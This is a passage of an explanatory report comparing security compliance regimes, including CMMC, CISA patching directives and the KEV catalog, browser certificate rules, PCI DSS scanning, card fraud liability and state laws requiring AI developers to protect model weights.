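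Officials and assessors disagree about what should come next. Harper reports that the Department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments and over half supported the pause and some reform. Davies told a conference that "compliance doesn't equal security" and criticized audits that capture a single moment. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a production line. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department who led CMMC in its early years, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that the standard should not be loosened.

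The Cyber AB shares some of Davies's criticisms. It considers much of the required paperwork out of proportion to its security value, and says it was strongly advised to use particular wording to pass. A certified contractor that makes a significant change to its network also needs a complete new audit, which discourages improvements much as FIPS certificates discourage bug fixes. The Cyber AB would let assessors examine only what has changed, and would add tests in which hired specialists try to break in.

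Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October 2026. The Cyber AB wants any new version of the program to recognize certificates firms already hold. If the new version does not, contractors that took the 2026 date seriously will be much like the vendors that promptly adopted the NSA's Suite B, having paid for audits that slower competitors avoided.

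## Deadlines that outsiders can check: patching directives and web encryption

The Pentagon had to rely on defense contractors' own scores because officials could not see inside their networks. Other security measures are visible from the internet. Anyone can connect to a public website and see whether it encrypts the connection and when its digital certificate expires. A scanner, a program that connects to many machines and records their replies, can often detect which version of a program a server runs, and so whether the owner has installed the latest fix. When a rule covers only measures like these, the rule-maker can check every organization subject to it each week at little cost.

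### Patching orders to civilian agencies

Since 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has issued binding operational directives, which are compulsory security orders to civilian agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, now runs the program.

The first directive, in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities that DHS scanners found on their internet-facing systems. Agencies previously had no fixed time limit. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives yearly results, counted from 21 May.

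| Year | Fixed within 30 days | Median time to fix | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

Officials attributed the drop in the last year to a 35-day government shutdown, which sent home many of the people who install fixes. The figures start when the directive did, so they don't measure how slow agencies were before it. But they come from DHS's scans, so they are more reliable than a contractor's score. In April 2019 DHS cut the limit for fixing critical vulnerabilities to 15 days and gave agencies 30 days for the next most serious group.

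GAO examined five directives. CISA checked two of them by scanning and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three, in many cases because its scanners could not reach equipment inside agency networks.

One of these three, from September 2016, gave agencies 45 days to protect firewalls and similar equipment from known hacking tools. After six months agencies had dealt with about half of the affected devices, and they did not report finishing until October 2018, almost two years late. DHS recorded every agency as finished, but two of the 12 in GAO's sample could not show that they were. Progress was slow partly because of weak checking and partly because agencies had to replace many obsolete devices, which takes longer than installing a patch.

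Agencies did report prompt compliance with another directive that CISA could not check by scanning. In September 2017 DHS ordered them to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and by April 2018 all had reported that none was left. This was a much smaller job, because 10 of the 12 sampled agencies had found no Kaspersky products.

Inspecting systems in person would be more reliable than self-reporting, but it is slow. DHS was supposed to assess 142 of the government's most important systems each year, but it assessed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019. The defense department's audit program later had a similar shortage of assessors.

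### Web encryption and forged email

The second directive that CISA checked by scanning was BOD 18-01, from October 2017. It required agencies to encrypt connections to their public websites with HTTPS, which the White House had already ordered in 2015. It also required them to use DMARC, a public record that sets out how other mail servers should handle a message that fails an authenticity check. Agencies had 90 days to start strengthening their DMARC records and a year to choose the strictest setting, "reject", which blocks messages with a forged government address.

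The email security company Agari found DMARC records on roughly a fifth of federal domains when the directive came out and on more than four fifths a year later. In May 2019, seven months after the last deadline, GAO found that agencies had made progress on most of the email and web requirements, but many had not met all of them. DHS had granted a temporary exception for agencies whose email vendors still depended on an old cipher.

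The rise in DMARC use is better evidence of the directive's effect than the spread of HTTPS is. Private websites were also switching to HTTPS in those years, because certificates had become free and browsers had begun to label unencrypted pages "not secure". Email senders faced no comparable pressure at the time.

### The catalog of exploited vulnerabilities

In November 2021 CISA began the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Each flaw must have an official identification number, credible evidence of exploitation, and a patch or other remedy. The accompanying directive, *BOD 22-01*, gave agencies two weeks to fix newer flaws and six months to fix those numbered before 2021. CISA later settled on three weeks for most new entries. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies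 to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalize agencies that missed a deadline.

Anyone may use the catalog, but its deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies, so researchers can compare those agencies with everyone else. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, made this comparison using internet scans by the security company Bitsight. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the listed flaws on time than other organizations did, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, for example, agencies met the deadline 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent for other organizations.

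Those figures suggest the deadline helps, although agencies still miss it often. But Bitsight sells security services and could detect only about a fifth of the catalog, mostly flaws in internet-facing systems. Larger organizations also fixed flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large, so their size may explain some of the apparent benefit.

Edwards also found that organizations of all kinds took a median of about 175 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Severity probably explains much of that gap. Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others, and listing made almost no difference to how quickly medium-severity flaws were fixed.

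In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans. Both groups received scan results, but only the agencies had a deadline, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the deadline's effect.

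But CISA was judging its own program and did not give the starting levels. Some early progress was also easy. Edwards found that flaws with a six-month deadline had typically been public for two and a half years when CISA listed them, so patches were ready.

Scanning seems to help even without a deadline. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the average repair time among infrastructure operators in CISA's scanning service fell from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024. Membership nearly doubled in that period, so newcomers may account for part of the change.

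None of these studies counts prevented attacks. The Record cites CISA's estimate that agencies' attack surface from internet-accessible KEVs shrank by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. That estimate is more informative than a count of certificates because attackers have used every flaw in the catalog, though an attacker who finds one flaw fixed can try another.

### Deadlines that browsers enforce

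Browser makers set security deadlines for websites worldwide without any legal authority. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to check who controls the site. If the certificate breaks the browser's rules, the visitor sees a full-page warning instead of the site. Browser makers and certificate authorities vote on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker can also impose its own.

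Browsers used this power to retire SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. An attacker who can produce two files with the same fingerprint may be able to forge a certificate. The forum's rules required authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, and Chrome and Firefox began to reject existing ones in January 2017. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that SHA-1's share of encrypted connections fell from 3.5 percent in May 2016 to 0.8 percent that October, so most of the remaining sites switched before the cutoff. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

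The timetable had exceptions. In January 2016 Mozilla withdrew a block on newly issued SHA-1 certificates within days of introducing it, because the block cut off users whose antivirus software or office network intercepted their connections. A month later Mozilla let Symantec, a certificate authority, issue nine more SHA-1 certificates to Worldpay, a payment company whose older card terminals could not accept anything newer. Microsoft moved its own cutoff from February to May 2017.

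Google next required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, so that a site's owner can see if someone else has obtained a certificate for the site. Google had used such logs in 2015 to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google planned to make Chrome require logging from October 2017 but gave authorities until April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018.

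The current timetable shortens the life of certificates. A thief who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, because browsers do not always notice when an authority cancels one early. In April 2025 the forum voted to cut the maximum from 398 days in three steps:

- 200 days from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
- 47 days from 15 March 2029

With 47-day certificates, a site must renew about eight times a year, so in practice its owner has to automate renewal. The gradual schedule gives owners time to do that. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down a proposal for the 398-day limit. Apple then announced that Safari would enforce it anyway from September 2020, and other browser makers did the same.

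### Why a warning works better than a fine

Suppose an online shop earns $10,000 a day and half its customers leave when they see a browser warning. The shop loses $5,000 a day until it installs a valid certificate, which may take an hour. A $1 million fine with a 1-in-200 chance of being imposed costs as much on average as one day of the warning, but the shop might not have to pay it for years. MORSECORP, the defense contractor that posted a false security score in January 2021, did not settle until 2025.

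The warning also appears without an inspector, because the browser checks the shop's certificate on every visit. The shop cannot avoid the warning by filing a plan to fix the certificate later, whereas an agency that misses a patching deadline usually files such a plan and keeps its systems running.

Browser makers have their own reason to grant delays. If Firefox blocks a site that people need, they can open it in another browser and may not come back. In October 2018 Mozilla postponed the last step in its removal of trust from Symantec's certificates because more than 1 percent of the million most popular sites still used them. A browser maker can measure this share and wait until it is small. The threat of being blocked therefore has to get most sites to replace their certificates beforehand, since the block itself mainly forces the last few to act.

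The method works only for what a browser can detect. A shop with a valid certificate and an encrypted connection can still be fraudulent or store card numbers carelessly. A warning page would also have had no effect on Worldpay's terminals, because nobody was browsing the web on them.

### A logging deadline nobody could see

The White House budget office, OMB, tried to set a deadline for something much less visible, the logging of activity on agencies' systems. In August 2021, after Russian hackers had entered several agencies through network software from the company SolarWinds, OMB issued memorandum M-21-31, which required agencies to keep the detailed logs investigators need to work out what an intruder did. The memorandum defined four tiers, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach the top.

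GAO reported in December 2023 that only three of 23 large civilian agencies had reached the advanced logging tier by August, and 17 were still in the lowest tier. Outsiders could not have discovered this by scanning the agencies' systems over the internet, because a scan can't show whether an agency keeps good logs or any at all.

The memorandum had problems besides poor visibility. GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* describes soaring storage costs and says that some of the required logs had little practical use. On 22 May 2026 OMB replaced the memorandum with M-26-14, in which it conceded that some of the old requirements "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Outside checks would have revealed the shortfall sooner but would not have paid for the storage. The old memorandum still had some effect. CyberScoop reports that OMB credited it in M-26-14 with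 improving basic logging.

Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) notes that the new policy took effect immediately. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the policy asks each agency for a risk-based plan for continuous monitoring and for hunting and investigating intruders. The policy sets out questions that agencies must be able to answer from their logs, instead of listing what to record. This could reduce waste, but it makes compliance harder to measure.

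### Patching deadlines in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026.

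CISA's catalog has also grown faster. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026 and 75 deadlines in the previous 60 days, or about 37 a month. In 2023, CISA was adding about 17 flaws a month.

Organizations were already falling behind. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of the catalog's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024. The share they left untouched rose from 12 to 16 percent. The security company Qualys found that the typical repair still took nine days, but the number of listed vulnerabilities on the machines it tracked had grown by 78 percent. Teams therefore worked about as fast as before but fixed a smaller share of the vulnerabilities. These figures cover organizations in general, not only federal agencies.

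On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its 2019 and 2021 patching directives with a new one. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) argues that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The urgency of each flaw now depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
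- Would the attacker gain full control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers lead to one of five timelines, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

| Timeline | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| 3 days and forensic investigation | Fix the flaw and check whether an attacker has already broken in |
| 3 days | Fix the flaw |
| 14 days | Fix the flaw |
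| 60 days | Fix the flaw |
| Fix on system upgrade | Fix the flaw at the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. CISA hopes agencies will use the time they save on minor flaws to fix the urgent ones faster. It has also stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) links this change to the directive.

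Agencies must meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The directive does not bind contractors, but it directs agencies to review their contracts with firms that run federal systems. FedRAMP (2026) has made matching rules mandatory for cloud providers by the same date.

Very short deadlines were already in use. On Tuesday, 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be common, but said in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

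The repair data support Beardsley. Sistany cites Qualys's finding that 60 to 70 percent of listed flaws were still open after seven days, even at organizations with mature security programs. In Bitsight's older data, federal agencies met one-week deadlines for critical flaws only about half the time. The new deadlines will probably speed up some urgent repairs, but agencies are likely to miss many of the deadlines at first.

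The directive also extends what CISA can check. An agency's deadline starts running when CISA lists a flaw or when the agency's own tools record it on a dashboard that CISA can see, whichever comes first. Sistany points out that CISA required automatic reporting to the dashboard before it attached deadlines to those reports. The reports let CISA notice if an agency stops looking for flaws, which would otherwise be a way to reduce its obligations. Software vendors have no equivalent duty, so a vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can leave it unfixed without any regulator knowing.

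CISA still depends partly on what some agencies choose to report. Agencies that do not report to the dashboard automatically must tell CISA every seven days which systems are reachable, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). Flaws in the lowest tier also have no deadline, so an agency that keeps postponing an upgrade can leave them open for years and still comply, unless a change such as a new KEV listing moves them to a faster timeline.

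## Where compliance and security come apart

The five regimes differ most in who checks compliance and what a missed date costs.

| Regime | Who checks | Consequence of missing the date | Waivers used | Change in practice | Evidence on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 (2026 cutoff) | Accredited laboratory, then the CMVP | No use in new systems | Agencies may accept the risk of old modules | Vendors fix flaws that testing finds | No comparison with untested modules |
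| CNSA 2.0 (from 2027) | NIAP and the officials who authorize systems | Lost sales | Exceptions for products with current validations | Too early to tell | None yet |
| FedRAMP (2014) | Assessor hired by the provider, then federal officials | No penalty | Agencies used unauthorized services without one | Some providers upgraded their government systems | A serious breach in 2023, but no comparison |
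| Defense contractors (2017) | The contractor itself | Occasional legal settlements | Plans for later fixes counted as compliance | Auditors still found basic gaps in 2019 and 2022 | Incident reports, but no comparison |
| Patching and web encryption | Internet scans and browsers | Warning pages for websites, no fines for agencies | Temporary exceptions and later cutoffs | Agencies fixed listed flaws faster than others did | CISA estimates fewer exposed flaws, but nobody counted attacks |

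Practice changed most clearly where someone could observe it directly, by testing a module or scanning a server. There is no good evidence on how any of the five mandates affected attacks.

Mitch and colleagues, who also lacked the public data to rank regimes by security, could say more about compliance across US industries. They found that it was weaker when any of four elements was poorly developed:

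- leadership with enough legal authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- verification
- enforcement

The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until a 2005 law allowed penalties. HIPAA, the health privacy law, allowed penalties, but there were too few people to apply them. The investigative staff enforcing it shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose.

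A regime can have all four elements and still certify insecure firms. This can happen in at least six ways, each of which has appeared in a US government program:

- Assessed companies pay their assessors, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP.
- The scope is narrow. A FIPS certificate stops at the module's boundary.
- The standard is older than the threat, or the certified code is.
- Companies attest to their own compliance and nobody inspects them, as with defense contractors after 2017.
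- Officials move the date when too many firms would fail, as they did with the contractors' outside audits in 2026.
- Effort goes into documents. Vendors seeking Orange Book ratings wrote design papers that their developers did not use.

### An insecure shop that passed six scans

The payment card industry provides the best test of paid assessors. Its standard, PCI DSS, applies to every business that handles card data, but only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year may have to undergo an on-site audit. The others complete a questionnaire and buy a quarterly security scan.

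In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers, which no outside scan can detect. The industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before they could pass.

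The researchers tried six commercial scanning services, two of them on free trials. The card industry's security council had approved four of the six. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required, then ordered another scan to see whether the shop would pass.

| Service | Price | Approved | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
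| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanning services certified a shop that still sent login details over an unencrypted connection. More expensive scans were not reliably stricter. The most expensive service left more flaws than the cheapest approved one, and it gave the same results as service 4, which used the same equipment and charged a sixth of the price.

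The services missed some flaws because certain programming errors are hard to find from outside, and specialist website scanners missed most of them too. But all six services detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, and four certified the shop anyway. The body of the paper concludes that five of the six broke the council's scanning guidelines, although its abstract says that none fully followed them.

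Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a lenient scanner may earn more because merchants who fail a scan might take their business elsewhere. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results. Strictness also burdens honest merchants. The strictest service raised a false alarm, and the researchers had to change harmless code to pass its scan.

The council tests scanners before approving them and told the researchers that it updates its test sites to prevent cheating. It also warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers. This feedback is a weak check on leniency because a merchant who passed easily has little reason to complain.

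### What the researchers found on live shops

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They chose checks that would not disrupt a working site. They found that 86 percent of the sites had at least one flaw for which they should have lost their certificate, and 43 percent had two or more.

The first figure probably overstates how dangerous the shops were. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63 percent of sites, was loading scripts from another source without checking whether anyone had altered them. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to tamper with a script. More serious problems were less common. Fourteen percent of sites failed to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 9 percent ran a vulnerable version of a remote login program. The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan because banks require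 one, but they could not confirm this.

Merchants may fix mainly what scanning services require them to fix. All six services required the test shop to block visitors from browsing its file folders, and none of the 1,203 live sites failed that check. Only one service required the shop to check external scripts, a protection that most live sites lacked. Two checks are thin evidence, and ordinary software defaults may explain the first result. But if merchants do respond this way, stricter scans would make live shops safer.

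### Allegations of copied audit reports

The six scanning services did run their scans. In 2026, however, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells AI tools for compliance, of helping customers pass audits that never properly took place. Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which business customers often demand before they buy software.

DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* that the company Delve gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors approved reports Delve had in effect written. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the investigation drew on a leaked spreadsheet and found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Auditors often reuse standard wording, so similarity alone does not prove that nobody did the tests.

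Delve's founders deny the allegations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes them as blaming "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". It also reports that Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

If the allegations are true, this is fraud rather than compliance theater. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face legal liability. The case also matters for government security because FedRAMP now accepts SOC 2 Type II reports from companies applying for its entry-level certification, and agencies that rely on those reports depend on auditors they did not choose.

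### Security gaps under full compliance

Honest assessors can also certify weak security if the standard has gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps by assuming an organization followed every requirement exactly. Six researchers divided up three US standards and read them line by line. They then asked four compliance experts to judge a sample of the problems they found, weighted towards the most serious.

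| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Problems judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (one standard of several) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Confirmation rates differed widely between the standards. The grid expert had seen only one of the nine problems in practice and pointed out that other grid standards cover some of the gaps. This expert had helped write the grid standards and may have been inclined to defend them. Still, all four experts said they had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, so the researchers' literal reading was realistic.

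Several problems came from narrow scope. The card standard applied only to the part of a company's network that held card data, so a company could pass with no protection elsewhere. An intruder could then break in through an unprotected office computer and work towards the card data. The tax rules let an agency drop its protections if it replaced information from the tax service with identical information from another source, even though either copy would be equally useful to an identity thief.

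Other requirements had become outdated. The tax rules made employees change their passwords regularly, although research shows that this encourages people to write them down near their desks, so an organization might have been safer without the rule. The card standard relied on antivirus software to stop malicious programs, but these often get past it.

Some rules discouraged companies from doing more to protect themselves. Under the card standard, assessors ran extra checks on companies that had installed certain optional monitoring tools, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing the tools. The grid regulator could fine companies for violations they found and reported themselves. The grid expert believed this discouraged companies from looking for weaknesses or sharing what they learned.

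Organizations can make up for a weak standard by doing more than it requires. For example, New York City's cybersecurity agency encrypted entire tax records, so its experts rejected a complaint that the rules left some names unprotected. Those names could still be exposed at an agency that did only the minimum.

Stevens and colleagues contacted the tax service nine times over three months about correcting its standard and received only automatic replies. But the card council, which they reached through a member organization, agreed to extend the next version of its standard beyond the part of the network that holds card data.

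### Questionnaires and preparation for audits

For most small merchants, the questionnaire is the only check on what happens inside the business. Rahaman and colleagues examined the longest version, which has 340 questions. A scanner cannot verify the 271 that concern company policies or software features, and it can check only 31 of the remaining 69. A bank therefore has to take the merchant's word for more than 90 percent of the answers.

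The researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying on the form, though a card brand may fine a merchant if a breach follows. Defense contractors who post false scores at least risk a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

On-site audits also take a lot of staff time to prepare for. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a 2018 inspection. A card industry assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies typically assign one or two people to preparation full-time for 30 to 40 days. Power companies often spend a year preparing.

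Some of this work improves security, because it includes overdue repairs that the assessor said companies were rushing to finish. But attackers can exploit the unrepaired flaws in the months before the rush. Target, a US retailer, passed a card security audit in September 2013, and in November thieves broke in and stole data on 40 million cards.

Sociologists described this behavior long before cybersecurity audits were common. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them. When the rules interfere with daily work, organizations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers can then show visitors the official procedure while employees follow another. They also avoid inspecting the work too closely, since that would reveal the difference.

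Decoupling is not always harmful. A technician who ignores an outdated password rule and uses a better method may protect the organization more than one who obeys. Decoupling becomes dangerous when staff skip the only procedure that would have stopped an attack.

Lauren Edelman applied related ideas to US civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The law did not spell out what employers had to do, so many created antidiscrimination offices and written policies as visible signs of compliance. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

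*NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from lawsuits over data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law rewards companies for adopting a recognized standard before a breach occurs. But if a court looks mainly at policies and certificates, a company can gain the legal protection without much of the security the standard is meant to provide.

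### Making shops pay for counterfeit fraud

In October 2015 the card brands tried a different approach in the United States by changing who paid for fraud with counterfeit cards. Thieves made these cards by copying the data on a real card's magnetic stripe. A chip is much harder to copy because it produces a new code for each purchase.

Before the change, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Afterward, the loss fell on whichever party had not adopted chips. Suppose a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy to buy a $1,000 television. If the shop could read only stripes, it now lost the $1,000. No inspector had to visit, and a shop could keep its old terminal if it was willing to bear the risk.

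Visa reported that within about two years, counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than 70 percent at shops that had installed chip readers. That figure leaves out shops that had not upgraded, where thieves could still use copied cards. Federal Reserve estimates cover the whole country:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | About $3.7 billion | About $2.9 billion |
| Remote, including online | About $3.4 billion | About $4.6 billion |
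| Total | About $7.1 billion | About $7.5 billion |

In-person fraud fell by about a fifth in a year, which is unusually direct evidence that a security rule reduced a particular kind of attack. But total fraud rose. A chip gives no protection when a customer types a card number into a website, so some thieves probably moved online. Online shopping was also growing, so remote fraud would have increased somewhat anyway. Thieves still had plenty of card numbers to use, as Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals compromised 60 million US cards in 2018.

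The card brands gave gas stations until October 2017, because chip readers for pumps were expensive to install, and later postponed that deadline to 2020 and then to 2021.

### The postponed deadline for early TLS

The card industry had less success with a rule against TLS 1.0, the first version of the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Researchers had found ways to attack it, and the card council told merchants to stop relying on it by 30 June 2016. In December 2015 the council postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018.

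Ten months after the later date, Rahaman and colleagues found that 62 percent of the shops in their survey still accepted TLS 1.0, even though all four approved services in their experiment had made the test shop turn it off. The live shops may have used more lenient scanners or obtained exceptions, or their banks may not have read the reports closely.

The shops had a commercial reason to keep TLS 1.0. They could immediately lose customers with old devices by turning it off, while the attacks were difficult and the researchers rated the risk as low. If an attack did succeed, the shop might never learn that TLS 1.0 was responsible. With counterfeit cards, by contrast, the shop could see the loss on its own account and knew a new terminal would prevent it.

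### Laws that make companies disclose breaches

Breach disclosure laws provide further evidence that regulation can reduce harm. US states adopted laws in different years requiring companies to tell people whose data had been stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average.

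Comparing states with and without a law gives stronger evidence than counting incidents before and after a rule, because the states without one show what might have happened anyway. But the data came from consumers' complaints, and many victims never complain. The laws may also have worked partly by prompting people to cancel their cards sooner, which limits the damage from a breach but doesn't make another breach less likely.

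Neither disclosure laws nor the liability shift required an assessor to certify that a company was secure. Both applied to frequent losses, and the liability shift also depended on someone tracing each loss to a particular shop.

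## Rules and proposals that oblige AI developers to protect model weights

Liability and disclosure rules work less well for stolen model weights than for card fraud, because the people harmed may never learn of the theft. Lawmakers have instead begun to write rules that apply before a theft happens. Most of the US rules in force require developers to publish and follow a security policy, but let them decide how strong it is. The closest US precedent for a required level of security was a January 2025 export rule, which the government abandoned before its security conditions took effect.

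### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

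"Unreleased" refers to the weights, so a company that sells access to a chatbot but keeps the model's weights private would still have to explain how it protects them.

The law sets no minimum for that protection. A company that promises that two employees must approve every copy of its weights breaks the law if it lets a single engineer copy them, while one that promises only "appropriate access controls" may not. Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise little. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare the promises, but a company may black out details that would endanger its security. It must then describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

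A company can also weaken its promise later without anyone's permission, but it has to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

No one routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits starting in 2030. That date was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. The enacted law has no such requirement. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a later Assembly analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

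Enforcement will therefore depend largely on insiders, as it does under the False Claims Act. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, and the law offers whistleblowers no share of the penalty.

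### A theft that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

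According to the California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill included narrowing the reporting requirement to incidents that actually cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and quietly used the model for espionage, the developer would not have to report the theft alone after discovering it, because nobody had been hurt.

This weakens the law as a source of evidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A summary that lists no stolen weights could mean only that no known theft had injured anyone. Requiring confidential reports of every confirmed theft would take developers little effort and give officials a better count.

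### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with stronger oversight.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duty for large developers | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework and undergo an annual audit |
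| Who oversees compliance | Attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An outside auditor and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

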